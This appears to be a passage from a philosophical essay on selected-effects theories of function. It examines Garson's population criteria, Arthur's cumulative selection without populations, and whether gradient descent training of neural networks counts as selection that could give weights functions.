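Francis Crick made a more basic criticism of Edelman in 1989. On any theory of how the brain matures, some synapses get stronger and others weaken or disappear, so Crick complained that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". If so, calling a process selection tells us almost nothing about it. In his 1993 article, Edelman replied only that Crick and other critics had misunderstood what selection is. Garson has more reason to worry, because GSE would then give functions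 to almost anything that changes the brain. Even an epileptic seizure might count as the function of the cells that produce it.

### Is strengthening enough?

Garson answers that selection requires the items to affect one another's chances of lasting. Imagine four nerve cells, with A connected to C and B connected to D. A and C are often active together, so their connection gets stronger, while B and D are not, so theirs gets weaker. One synapse has done better than the other, but neither affected the other, so this is construction rather than selection. It would be selection if A and B were both connected to C and the success of one connection deprived the other of something it needed.

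So strengthening an existing synapse does not by itself give it a new function. It can only amplify functions the synapse already has. For a synapse to gain a new function, the brain must strengthen or keep it *over* some other synapse because of what it does. Garson has good reason to insist on this, because nearly every change that depends on activity reinforces itself: a synapse that gets used becomes more likely to be used again. If this were enough for a function, the brain would be full of cases like the leaking hose, where the leak sustains itself but has no function.

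Growing more synapses is not enough either. If one cell forms new connections more readily than its neighbour, that doesn't help any of its existing synapses last longer. But if cells with many synapses are less likely to die, there may be selection between the *cells*. Likewise, Garson thinks that an addict's drug-seeking could acquire a function by displacing other behaviours, even if every change to the synapses turned out to be construction. A pathway or behaviour in an artificial network might also be selected over others even if no individual weight was.

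In his 2012 paper, however, Garson does not require competition. Two synapses on the same cell can help each other, and one may then last longer because it makes better use of a plentiful resource. Garson counts this as selection because the synapses affect each other's chances of lasting.

### Rocks

The standard objection to dropping the copying requirement is that the resulting theory assigns functions to things that plainly have none. Philosophers call this the *liberality problem* and have mostly used rocks as the example.

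The simplest case is Kingsbury's beach, where harder rocks outlast softer ones because they resist erosion. But resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness, and a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population, because how long one lasts does not affect how long the others last. The same reply works for stars. Light stars burn longer than heavy ones, but survival is not the function of their low mass, and stars do not affect one another's chances of lasting.

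Karen Neander then suggested piling the rocks up. When waves hit the pile, the rocks rub together and the harder ones help to wear down the softer ones, so they do affect one another's chances. Garson answered by borrowing a measure called *linkage* from John Matthewson:

linkage = pairs that affect each other ÷ all possible pairs

Ten rocks in a triangular stack, with rows of four, three, two and one, form 45 possible pairs. Only 18 of those pairs touch, so the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. Synapses competing for a single muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1, because if one succeeds, all the rest fail. Garson suggested either requiring a linkage well above 0.5 or treating the matter as one of degree, in which case the stacked rocks would have functions only to a very low degree.

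One difficulty is that whole brain regions have a lower linkage than the rocks. A part of the hippocampus that Garson discusses has about 250,000 cells of the main type. If each were in contact with 10,000 others, the linkage would be about 0.08. Garson replies that the relevant population is only the few synapses competing for the same target. But the result then depends on where one draws the boundary, and one can also redraw it for rocks. Roloff points out that three rocks that all touch one another have a linkage of exactly 1.

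Rocks that move around can also meet the requirement. Peter Schulte imagined a rockfall, in which rocks smash into one another as they roll down a mountain. Conley (2020), reviewing Garson's 2019 book *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter*, imagined a machine violently shaking rocks in a large container. Almost every rock collides with almost every other, and the hard ones outlast the soft ones. Conley took this as a sign that the older theorists might have been right, and that biologists' idea of a population may depend on reproduction.

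Schulte's proposed remedy was to require that the members of a population compete in a stricter sense, in which one harms another by doing the very thing that benefits itself. Two mice running for the same piece of food compete in this sense, because getting the food benefits the faster one and deprives the other. A mouse that falls off a ledge onto another mouse harms it without competing. The tumbling rocks don't compete either, since a hard rock gains nothing from grinding down a soft one and gets slightly worn itself.

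### Why not let the rocks have functions?

Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, suggests conceding the point, and sees no good reason to say that selection requires the members of a population to interact. Two plants at the edge of a desert can differ in how well they survive drought without affecting each other, and the simplest mathematical models of natural selection leave out such interactions. Many other models assume that individuals interact only with their neighbours, so high linkage can't be essential either. Garson's test would also, oddly, count small stones that each wave picks up and mixes together as a population, but not larger stones in a pile. Garson objected that the copying requirement is arbitrary, so it is awkward if the replacement is arbitrary too.

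Bourrat holds that the hardness of the rocks on the beach does have the function of resisting erosion, but a weak and uninteresting one. When organisms reproduce, a useful change can spread and later changes can build on it, which makes eyes and hearts possible. Useful changes cannot spread this way among things that merely last. Bourrat suggests measuring how much change selection has produced and treating function as a matter of degree, so that a heart would score very high and a rock very low.

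Garson thinks that this abandons what the theory was meant to explain. Biologists do not say that a rock malfunctions when it erodes, and a definition of function that departs so far from their usage has probably picked out the wrong thing. Garson answers the worry about arbitrariness by saying that functions are supposed to be objective. If a population were just the wolves in some area, an ecologist could draw the boundary around northern Idaho or the whole of North America, and what counts as a function could change with it. By contrast, whether animals affect one another's chances of survival does not depend on anyone's choice.

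This is a good reason to prefer interactions to lines on a map, but not to prefer them to copying, since whether one thing is a copy of another is equally objective. The case against copying still rests on the parity argument.

The older theory, which requires copying, faces counterexamples like the rocks too. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals could undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions, since they can split and pass on their structure. Yet a crystal that fails to split is not malfunctioning. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps. Smooth ones happen to fall in more often, so before long nearly all the bearings are smooth. Their smoothness has no function, even though copying and differential success are both present. Requiring copying therefore does not solve the liberality problem, and Garson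 offers the restriction to populations to help both theories.

### The 2024 definition

Garson now accepts much of Schulte's diagnosis but thinks that competition needs something to compete *over*. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking may harm the others that drink there, and does so in the course of helping itself, but it isn't thereby competing with them. Garson also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, since animals can help one another to reach the water as well as get in the way. The revised theory keeps the old definition of a function but defines a population as a collection of individuals that meet three conditions:

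- They are of the same type.
- They affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing.
- They do so because, in using some common resources, they affect one another's ability to use those resources.

The tumbling rocks knock pieces off one another, but they fail the last condition because there is no resource that they all use. Synapses that share a limited supply of a chemical easily meet it. If synapses instead harm one another directly, it is less clear that they meet it, because they would need to share some other resource, such as space on the receiving cell. Garson's 2012 example of selection without competition is also in doubt. If the resource is practically unlimited, one synapse's use of it leaves no less for the other, so the pair would qualify only if helping each other improved their access to it.

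The definition may still include some rocks. Suppose a beach has a few sheltered hollows, each big enough for one rock. A rock that fits into a hollow escapes the waves and keeps other rocks out. Nerve cells may compete for space on their targets in a similar way. Garson could reply that a rock does not *use* a hollow, but the definition would then need an account of use that does not assume the user has functions. Clay crystals growing from the same limited supply of minerals raise a similar difficulty.

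There are also doubts about the condition that members must be of the same type, which is meant to exclude competition between species. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this condition is either arbitrary or, on a more principled reading, fails to exclude such competition. The article proposes that functions should come only from selection for some *service*.

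It is also still hard to say where a population ends. Roloff, writing before the revision, discusses an octopus whose brain has one connection that makes it attack crabs and another that makes it retreat. After a painful encounter with a crab, the first connection weakens. Garson takes the two competing connections to be the population. But neither connection survives unless the octopus does, and the octopus competes with other octopuses, so their nerve cells seem to belong to the population too. The 2024 definition does not clearly rule this out, since nerve cells in different octopuses are of the same type and depend indirectly on the same supply of food. One could sensibly reply that the selection we want to explain took place between two connections in one brain, but that uses the explanation to pick out the population, when the population was supposed to help us decide whether there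 was selection to explain.

### What a network would need

If we accept the 2024 definition, it gives a fairly clear test for artificial networks.

For training to count as this kind of selection, a network would need several *individuals* of the same type, some of which last longer than others. Single weights fit this poorly because ordinary training keeps every weight from start to finish, however much its value changes. A weight can be "lost" only in the sense that it comes to have little influence. Pathways are more promising because they can form during training and later fade.

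The individuals would also have to use a common *resource*. Learning from the same training examples is not enough, because one pathway can use an example without leaving less of it for the others. Some computer models of the brain make connection strength a limited resource by holding constant the total strength of the connections to a cell, so that one can grow only if others shrink. Garson points out that such a rule does not explain what produces the competition in a real brain. In an artificial network the rule could itself produce the competition, but plain gradient descent does not include it.

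Finally, the definition requires *rivalry* over the resource, or at least some effect of one individual's use on another's. Showing that useful pathways grew while useless ones faded would not be enough, since this could be construction on one side and disuse on the other. A better experiment, suggested by the darkened kittens, would test whether a pathway that fades during normal training survives when its supposed rival is inactive. Experiments would have to settle whether pathways in real networks behave this way. A whole network trained by itself cannot meet the definition, because it shares nothing with any other network.

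## A single lottery ticket altered until it wins: selection in a population of one

Lewontin's conditions require parents and offspring, and Garson's definition requires several individuals that use a common resource. A single thing that changes over time but never reproduces satisfies neither. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that such a thing can still undergo selection.

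Arthur is mainly concerned with biological cases that lack a normal population, such as Gaia, the whole system of life and its environment on Earth, which some scientists think keeps itself habitable. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that there is only one Earth and it has no daughter planets, so natural selection can't have shaped it. Arthur agrees that this would not be natural selection. But natural selection might be one example of a wider kind of process, *cumulative selection*, which doesn't need a population.

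### The letter lock and the lottery

The central example comes from Dawkins's 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. Arthur presents it as a combination lock with 23 wheels, lettered A to Z, which opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Neander instead used a lottery in which a player must match seven numbers between 1 and 30. A player who redraws all seven each time would need nearly 22 billion tries on average, while one who keeps every matching number and redraws only the others would need about 76.

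Dawkins's program bred copies of the phrase, but Arthur's version has no copies. There is one lock, and its wheels spin, or one ticket, and someone erases the wrong numbers and writes in new ones. With one try a second, the time it takes to open the lock depends on what happens to the correct letters:

- *Nothing is kept.* All 23 letters must come up together. This takes 26²³ seconds on average, or about 10²⁵ years.
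- *Letters stay fixed, but only in order from left to right.* This takes 23 × 26 − 22 = 576 seconds. The first letter takes 26 tries on average. Each later one adds only 25, because it sometimes comes up on the same spin as the letter before it.
- *Letters stay fixed in any order.* This takes about 26 × (ln 23 + 0.577), or 97 seconds. At first almost any wheel can make progress, so the early matches come quickly. The last wheel takes 26 tries by itself.

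Even a large population would not let the method that keeps nothing find a long phrase. A billion tries are enough to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion locks with a billion tries each would be enough for only about twelve.

In the any-order version, each wheel has a 1 in 26 chance of success on every spin, whatever the others show, so the lock runs 23 independent searches at once. The ordered version is more like the evolution of a complicated organ, in which later changes are useful only once earlier ones are in place. Arthur compares it to turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time when every step has to be a real word: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The last step, from TALL to TAIL, is possible only because of the changes before it.

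### Arthur's three conditions

Arthur describes a system by its *features*, such as the letters on the wheels, and calls their values at a given moment its *state*. The system is subject to cumulative selection if it meets three conditions:

- *Variation*: the values of its features vary randomly over time.
- *Differential persistence*: some states last longer than others.
- *Memory*: the current state lasts about as long as recent states did.

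A state's persistence is the time it takes to change by some set amount. A change that makes the state less persistent will soon be followed by another, while one that makes it more persistent will tend to last. The system therefore spends most of its time in persistent states. Arthur calls a feature an *adaptation* if it makes the state more persistent.

In the any-order version, a lock with no correct letters gains at least one on 59% of spins, while a lock with 22 correct letters changes on only 4%. The nearly finished state lasts longer, as differential persistence requires. The ordered version fits less well, as Arthur acknowledges. Only the next letter counts, so every unfinished state lasts 26 spins on average, however many letters are correct.

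Memory requires the lock to keep most of its gains. Suppose correct wheels occasionally come loose and spin again. Arthur's formula for the any-order version implies that the process breaks down if each correct wheel comes loose more than about once in 550 spins. At that rate, a lock with one letter missing is as likely to lose a letter as to gain the last one.

Lewontin's conditions are meant to follow as a special case, in which the system is a whole population and its state is the mix of traits in it. The match is loose, however, because a population can persist without being well adapted. If long-beaked birds have an advantage *s* and make up a fraction *p* of the population, Arthur calculates that the mix persists for a time proportional to 1/(*sp*(1 − *p*)), which is the same for 1% long beaks as for 99%.

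Arthur's conditions also cover some populations that Lewontin's exclude. In one model of animals and the microbes inside them, animals with more microbes have more young, but the young get their microbes at random from a pool that all the adults contribute to. Offspring therefore don't resemble their parents in microbe number, so Lewontin's heritability condition fails. Arthur's memory condition still holds, because the average number of microbes changes little from one generation to the next.

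### Sieves, random search and drift

The term "cumulative selection" would be useless if it covered every process of change, so Arthur lists some that it excludes. One is Neander's *progressive sieve*, a tube with a series of meshes, each finer than the one above. If you pour in gravel, only the smallest stones reach the bottom. The sieve fails the variation condition because it sorts a fixed stock of stones without changing any of them, even though the result looks like repeated selection. The beach where soft rocks wear away before hard ones fails for the same reason.

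Random search has variation, and some of the states it finds may last longer than others, but it has no memory. A lock that loses all its letters at every spin can't build on earlier successes. Genetic drift, in which a trait becomes common through luck, lacks differential persistence. The philosopher Robert Brandon has argued that drift satisfies Lewontin's conditions, because some variants leave more offspring than others by luck. Arthur replies that the condition concerns the *chances* of lasting or reproducing, which are equal for all variants under drift.

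Even with these exclusions, cumulative selection is not sufficient for function. A ball on a bumpy tray that someone keeps shaking gently seems to meet all three conditions. Its position varies randomly and in small steps, and it stays longer in deep dips than in shallow ones. Being in the deepest dip would count as an adaptation in Arthur's sense. But the ball's position is not *for* anything, and a ball that gets shaken out of the dip has not malfunctioned.

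This is no objection to Arthur, who offers a theory of adaptation, not of function. A theory of function could exclude the ball by also requiring complexity, but many ordinary biological traits would then lose their functions too. Arthur calls an adaptation *complex* if random search would take an extremely long time to find it, which is true of the phrase on the lock but not of a dip in a small tray. A slight increase in limb length is not complex by this measure, though it may well have spread because it helped animals to run.

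### Does selection need a population by definition?

Many philosophers, including Elliott Sober, treat selection as something that happens in populations. One could satisfy them by counting each alteration of the ticket as a birth, or by treating all the numbers it might have carried as an abstract population. Arthur thinks neither is necessary, because a single ticket is being modified and the word "selection" implies only that there are several options, as when a listener selects a station on one radio.

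This is a reasonable defence of the word "selection", but a diner also selects a dish, and we don't need a theory of selection to explain that. For functions, it matters whether the process explains why the ticket has the numbers it has, as natural selection is supposed to explain why zebras have stripes. Philosophers already disagree about how much natural selection explains.

### Sober's classroom

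In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober imagined a class that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the class reads that well, but not why Sam, one of the children, can read at that level. Sam might be able to because his grandmother spent a lot of time reading with him, as Nanay (2005) recounts in *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*.

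Sober thought natural selection was like the admission rule. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and only the daughter has a useful mutation. The son dies young, while the daughter survives and passes the mutation to a child. The child has the mutation because it arose in her mother and she inherited it, and her uncle's death seems to have nothing to do with that. Selection explains why the mutation is common in the population, but not why the child has it.

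Neander conceded this for a single round of selection but not for cumulative selection, where each round affects what can arise in the next. Buller, in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrates her argument with a trait that requires three new genes. Selection has already spread two of them through the whole species, so the trait needs only one more mutation. Without that selection, it might have needed two mutations at once. If each had a chance of one in a million, the chance of both would be one in a trillion. Selection therefore helps explain how the trait arose, as well as how it spread.

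Buller, who sides with Sober, replies that selection made the trait more likely to arise *somewhere* in the population, but no more likely to arise in one animal than in another. This is only partly convincing, because if every animal has the first two genes, each has a better chance of getting the third. The reply is stronger if we assume that an animal could not have had different parents. Since this animal's parent had the two genes, how common they were elsewhere makes no difference to the animal.

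Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection and Individuals*, shows how much depends on such assumptions. Sober asks why this animal has the trait rather than lacking it. If selection had worked differently for the past hundred generations, different animals would have bred, and Sober thinks this one would never have existed. Those who disagree have to identify the same animal in the alternative history, and Helgeson argues that none of them has worked out how. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, had already objected that Sober's argument relies on a faulty test of what is relevant to an explanation.

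### Nanay on limited resources

Nanay defends Neander's conclusion but relies on scarcity instead. If there is only enough food for 100 animals, the death of one without the useful trait leaves more food for those that have it. If there had not been enough food for both the mother and the uncle in Sober's example, the mother might have survived to breed only because the uncle died. Selection explains his death, so it would also help explain why her child exists and has the trait.

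This argument may prove too much. If a falling brick had killed the uncle, that would also have left more food for the mother, and any harmless oddity she passed on would depend on the brick. Nanay accepts this but points out that the brick would not have killed the uncle for lacking the oddity, so the child's trait would depend on his death but not on selection. Helgeson's question remains, because if the uncle had lived and the mother had starved, the child would not have existed, with or without the trait.

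Garson sides with Sober. Selection explains why zebras generally have stripes, but Garson doubts that it explains why one zebra, Amadi, has them. To explain that, we would need to know how Amadi developed and what it inherited. Garson accepts Neander's point that selection can make a trait more likely to appear by making its precursors more common, but thinks this explains only why the trait exists in the population at all. Garson also thinks the dispute has little bearing on functions, because biologists who describe the function of stripes are talking about zebras in general.

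### When there is only one individual

The dispute over what selection explains matters more when there is only one ticket. If selection explains only how common a trait is in a population, as Sober holds, there is nothing for it to explain, because a single ticket either has the winning numbers or doesn't. Someone who agrees with Sober could therefore say that altering a ticket until it wins isn't selection, or that calling it selection adds nothing.

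Neander's argument doesn't depend on frequencies in the same way. The winning combination appeared after about 76 draws instead of 22 billion because the ticket kept its earlier matches. Keeping those matches helps explain how the combination arose, and the explanation involves no other tickets.

The objections to Neander's argument are also weaker here. Buller distinguished between a trait's arising somewhere in the population and its arising in a particular animal, but with one ticket there is no difference. Sober assumed that the animal would not have existed if selection had been different. But the ticket existed before anyone altered its numbers, so if the winning numbers had been different, the same ticket would now have different numbers on it. Helgeson notes that we usually identify people across imagined alternatives by their continuity with an actual past. This works when the alternatives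 branch off within one lifetime, as they do for the ticket. So one could accept Sober's conclusion about zebras and still hold that the rule of keeping matches explains why this ticket has its numbers.

Nanay's argument doesn't help, because the ticket has no rivals whose loss would leave it more resources. The numbers do exclude one another in a sense, since each space on the ticket can hold only one. But a number that has never appeared on the ticket is not an individual and doesn't use any resources.

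Even if the process explains the ticket's numbers, they may not have functions. On Garson's theory they have none, because there is no population. The example of the ball on the tray suggests that Garson has good reason for some such restriction. Neander's argument about explanation applies to the ticket more easily than her definition of function does, because the definition refers to genotypes and ancestors.

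Millikan's theory gives an odder result, because it ties direct functions to copying. Arthur points out that it makes no difference to the search whether someone corrects the same ticket or copies the numbers onto a new one each time. But a series of new tickets might count as a family of copies, with each matching number copied because it matched, while a single corrected ticket would not. Whether the winning numbers had direct functions would then depend on whether someone had used new tickets, even if the draws and the results were the same.

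## A network adjusted by gradient descent

The numbers on the lottery ticket came up at random, and someone kept those that matched. Gradient descent instead calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the network's error, then moves it that way. A network small enough to compute by hand shows how much difference this makes.

### Three steps with one weight

As in the earlier one-weight example, the output is the input times the weight. The only training example has an input of 1 and a right answer of 1. The loss is now half the square of the error, so that the slope is just the output minus the right answer, times the input. The weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1.

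| Steps taken | Weight | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.328 | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.266 | −0.729 |

Each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the weight and 1. After 22 steps the weight has passed 0.9, and it keeps approaching 1 without reaching it.

The slope of −1 at the start means that raising the weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.01, and lowering it by 0.01 would raise the loss by about as much. As before, the computer uses calculus to get the slope from a single run with the weight at 0, without ever trying a worse value and dropping it.

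Gradient descent doesn't check whether the new value lowers the loss either. With a learning rate of 2.5, the first step would take the weight from 0 to 2.5, and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 1.125. A process that kept only the changes that lowered the loss would go back to 0. Gradient descent continues to −1.25 and then to 4.375, and the loss grows each time. Engineers avoid this by choosing a smaller learning rate, but that doesn't add a test to the procedure.

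This makes one common description of training misleading. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls the training of language models a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce error are "more likely to be retained". In the small network, a weight of 0.1 produces less error than a weight of 0, but it is retained for only one step, just as 0 was.

### Sorting things and altering them

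The objection that gradient descent is not selection is best stated using a distinction from Levins and Lewontin's *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983). In *transformational* change, a collection changes because each member changes. The stars as a whole evolve because every star goes through the same life history, and on Lamarck's theory giraffes as a whole got longer necks because each giraffe stretched. In *variational* change, the members differ from one another, and the proportions of the different types shift as some persist and others disappear, so the whole changes even if no member does. Levins and Lewontin credit Darwin with seeing that evolution is variational, and they knew of no other historical process with this form.

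Gradient descent looks like a case of transformation. Training alters a single network, so there is no population in which proportions could shift. The blog post *Optimisation* listed gradient descent among selective processes, and a commenter made much the same objection: "There's no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really."

The order of events also differs. Levins and Lewontin explain that biologists call mutations random because whatever produces them operates without regard to what the organism needs or where it lives, not because they have no causes. The environment then sorts the variants. In gradient descent, the loss determines which change occurs, and there are no variants to sort afterwards.

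However, training is not transformational in every sense. In the theories that Levins and Lewontin have in mind, change comes from within, as a fixed series of stages, and the outside world only triggers or blocks it. A network has no built-in course, so if the right answer were 5 instead of 1, the weight would move toward 5. Training resembles Darwinian evolution in this respect, because the surroundings shape the result in detail.

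The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, makes the distinction exact. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses it to split any change in an average into two parts:

change in average = (change in proportions × old values) + (new proportions × change in values)

with each product added up over all the types. Suppose that half of a population of weights are at 0 and half are at 0.2, so the average is 0.1. If the 0.2 type increases to 95% of the population, the average rises to 0.19. No single weight has changed, so the whole change belongs to the first part. In the one-weight network, the weight itself goes from 0.1 to 0.19, and it makes up 100% of the "population" before and after. The whole change belongs to the second part.

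Frank nevertheless describes natural selection and gradient descent with one law. In a simple population, the change that selection causes equals the slope of success with respect to the trait, multiplied by the variance (how spread out the trait is). A gradient step equals the slope of performance multiplied by the learning rate. As the members of a population become more alike, the first slope becomes the second. The same mathematics applies to a single set of weights if another quantity replaces the variance.

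That replacement matters for the question about functions. If every member of a population has a weight of 0.1, the variance is zero and selection stops, even if 0.2 would be much better. Gradient descent moves a single weight of 0.1 anyway, because an engineer has chosen a learning rate. Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it does not imply that the two processes work by the same causes.

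### What the loss explains

The best reply to all this is that populations never mattered to etiological theories for their own sake. Wright's formula requires only that a thing is there because of what it does. Nobody set the weight by hand, and training brought it close to 1, rather than to 0.5 or −3, because weights near 1 produce a small loss. If anything, the effect explains the trait more tightly here than in biology, where chance events such as lightning can kill a well-adapted animal.

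The reply also bears on whether training really tries anything. The network with a weight of 0.1 actually ran on the example. Its output fell short by 0.9, and that shortfall caused the next change. So training tests the current network against real data at every step, but it doesn't test any alternatives.

It is less clear that a value's own effect explains why the weight has that value. The weight is 0.19 because of the output it produced at 0.1. The output it produces at 0.19 comes too late to explain that value, and instead explains why 0.271 replaces it. Until the weight settles, each value's output explains why that value is replaced. A value helps to keep itself in place only when it is near 1, where the error is too small to move the weight much. The leaking hose also helps to keep itself in place.

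One could describe the trait more broadly, as a connection that passes the input on with a positive sign. This connection first appears at 0.1, and training strengthens it while it is still reducing the loss. But Garson holds that strengthening a synapse gives it no new function unless the brain strengthens it *over* another synapse, and here there is no other connection.

A cup of tea raises the same difficulty. If it cools each minute by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's, its temperature follows the same arithmetic as the weight. The tea's temperature determines how much heat it loses, and losing heat changes its temperature, until it reaches room temperature and stays there because it no longer gains or loses heat. Yet tea isn't supposed to be at room temperature, and it doesn't malfunction when a flask keeps it hot. The reply therefore shows that the training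 loss explains the weight's value, but not that the weight has a function.

### Rivals that never existed

Another commenter on *Optimisation* suggested that if a function requires alternatives and gradient descent produces none, merely possible alternatives may be enough. Gradient descent could be seen as selecting among all the small steps the network might take, with the slope as the score on which they compete. A network with one weight can only move up or down, but one with a billion weights can move in endlessly many directions, and the gradient identifies the best one.

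The philosopher Rosa Cao's *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* offers the most developed support for this idea. It proposes that a trait's function is what the trait is under selection pressure to do now, not what selection favoured in the past. The pressure depends on which neighbouring forms would do better or worse. In machine learning, the loss plays the part of fitness, and gradient descent that of differential reproduction or retention. The neighbouring forms need not exist, as long as they would do worse and some process would push the system away from them.

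This view has some support. On Buller's weak theory, a trait can have a function even if no alternative to it ever arose, and biologists often explain why a trait stays common by saying that any mutant without it would do badly. But Buller still requires heredity, and Cao deliberately drops the requirement of history, partly so that a system assembled by accident can have functions. Cao's theory of function may be a good one, but it isn't etiological, so it can't show that training is the kind of history that etiological theories require.

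The larger problem is that possible rivals are too easy to find. A stone rolling down a hill takes the steepest of many possible paths. If paths not taken were enough for selection, every process with a direction would be selection, and we would learn nothing by calling gradient descent selection. Possible rivals also have no effects. A weight of −0.1 never produced an output, so its badness never caused anything. The weight changed because of a calculation about the network with that weight at 0. Likewise, when the person chose between two hypotheses by reflection alone, the accepted hypothesis could not have survived by producing tomatoes.

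So merely possible variants cannot substitute for real ones on a selected-effects theory. They help describe how the loss steers the weight, but the objection is compatible with the loss steering it.

### Weights, states and answers

The whole network has no real rivals, but something smaller or shorter-lived, such as a single weight, might. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies useful patterns of weights and diminishes the rest. But single weights have no genotype, so Neander's definition doesn't apply. Hull, Langman and Glenn's definition requires replication, and weights don't replicate. They also fail Garson's test, because training keeps all of them to the end. Groups of weights might do better, but that depends on how they affect one another.

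The successive states of the network look more promising. The state with a weight of 0.1 gives rise to the state with 0.19, much as a parent gives rise to a child. This relation seems to meet Kingsbury's three conditions for descent. The states resemble each other, the first causes the second, and changing the first would have changed the second in the same direction. For example, a weight of 0.2 would have led to 0.28 instead of 0.19. A difference of 0.1 between two parent states becomes a difference of 0.09 between their successors, so the resemblance is strong, although it fades as both lines approach the same value.

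Every state of the network has exactly one successor, whether its loss is high or low, so no state leaves more successors than another. Hull and colleagues require some variants to replicate *more* than others because of how they interact with the environment, so their condition isn't met. Gradient descent doesn't count as selection on Garson's theory either, because every state lasts for one step and no two exist at the same time, so they can't use a common resource. Neander's definition again doesn't apply. Engineers sometimes save several states of a network and keep the one that does best on new examples. That would be choosing among real alternatives, but it is an addition to gradient descent.

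The remaining candidate is the network's behaviour on particular examples, such as answering "cat" to a certain picture. This is closest to the pigeon. The network really produces its answers, and their results feed back into what it does next. But the pigeon had to peck the button before food could make pecking more common. In the one-weight network, the training example supplies the right answer of 1 from the start, and the output moves towards it without ever having been 1. The final behaviour can't be there because earlier instances of it worked, since there were no earlier instances. (Training by reward, where the network's own attempts earn a score, is different in this respect.)

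Conflicts between examples also turn out differently from contests between behaviours. Erden and Faltings (2025) point out in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that the gradient reflects the average effect of all the examples, so conflicting demands can result in a midpoint between them. Suppose two examples both have an input of 1, but the right answer is 0 for one and 1 for the other. The weight settles at 0.5, so neither answer drives out the other and the network's output is wrong for both examples.

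Erden and Faltings also discuss networks that learn a second task without further training on the first. Performance on the first task drops sharply, because nothing in the new loss penalises losing the old behaviour. This supports the weaker claim that whether a behaviour persists can depend on its effect on the loss. But it is not by itself evidence of selection, since the temperature of a cup of tea would also change if someone moved it to a colder room, and no selection would be involved.

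### Arthur's argument, and a unit that gets stuck

Cumulative selection is the one account on which the lack of rivals doesn't matter, and Arthur applies it to neural networks directly. The system is the network, its features are the weights, and it meets the three conditions as follows:

- *Variation*: each step uses a random selection of the training data, so the weights vary randomly.
- *Differential persistence*: a state with a large loss has a large gradient and soon changes, while a state close to the best one changes slowly.
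- *Memory*: the learning rate is small, so each state is similar to the last.

Arthur concludes that this form of training, *stochastic* gradient descent, performs cumulative selection on the weights. Arthur says the example is mostly meant to stimulate ideas, so one should not make too much of the conclusion. Still, Arthur's argument is the clearest available that gradient descent is selection without a population.

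Arthur admits that the variation is not completely random, since the gradient biases it, but sees little harm in allowing biased searches. Selective breeding is supposed to be a precedent, because people control the variation among the offspring and the process still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. A dog breeder does influence which puppies are born by choosing the parents, but breeding is selective because some puppies still turn out better than others and the breeder breeds from those. The comparison leaves this out. Gradient descent is more like having one puppy in each generation, deciding in advance how it will differ from its parent, and always breeding from it.

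The condition of differential persistence holds in the one-weight network, where the weight moves by 0.1 on the first step but by only 0.01 when it has reached 0.9. The condition does not hold in general, because the size of the gradient depends on how steep the loss is, not how high it is.

Many networks contain units that output zero when the sum of their weighted inputs is negative, and otherwise pass the sum on unchanged. If one such unit has a single weight of −1, and the input and the right answer are both 1 as before, the sum is −1, so the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5, the same as in the first row of the table. Raising the weight slightly, to −0.99, would still give an output of 0, so the slope of the loss is 0. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weight at −1 permanently, although a weight of 1 would remove the error. A weight that starts at −0.01 also never changes, whereas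 one that starts at 0.01 ends up close to 1.

This result is awkward for Arthur's definitions. No state could be more persistent than the useless weight's, so that weight would count as an adaptation just as much as the useful one. Arthur could accept this, since the conditions require only that some states last longer than others, whether or not those states are good. But then training selects for a flat loss, and selection no longer has the connection to usefulness that made it a plausible source of functions.

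In a real network, the unit is stuck only if its sum is negative for every training example, so an input of −1, which gives a sum of 1, could let the weight move again. Changes in earlier units may also alter what the stuck unit receives. Natural selection can get stuck too, when every small change reduces fitness. But in a population with even a few positive weights, those would soon replace the negative ones. Random changes to the stuck weight could also eventually produce a positive value, whereas the gradient at the stuck weight doesn't indicate that a positive value would be better.

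Persistence can have another irrelevant cause. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, sometimes to zero. At zero, any weights would stay the same, however badly the network performed.

### Does random sampling supply the variation?

Arthur's condition of variation relies on the random choice of training data. The one-weight network has no such randomness, because it has only one example. Suppose instead that it has two examples, both with an input of 1, and with right answers of 0.8 and 1.2. A step that uses both takes the weight from 0 to 0.1, as before. A step that uses one of them at random takes it to 0.08 or 0.12. Once the weight reaches 1, a step that uses both leaves it there, while a step that uses one at random moves it to 0.98 or 1.02.

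So sampling makes the weight vary, but each random step still goes in the direction that lowers the loss on the chosen example, and nothing tests the result. Whether the weight lands on 0.98 or 1.02, training continues from there. Sampling doesn't get the stuck unit to change either. If its slope is zero for every example, it is zero for every random batch.

One can also ask whether training needs the randomness. Many researchers thought that it did, and that sampling was part of the reason why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, of which 50,000 are for training. They trained a common type of image network either on random batches of 128 pictures or on all 50,000 at once, then measured its accuracy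 on other pictures:

| Method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
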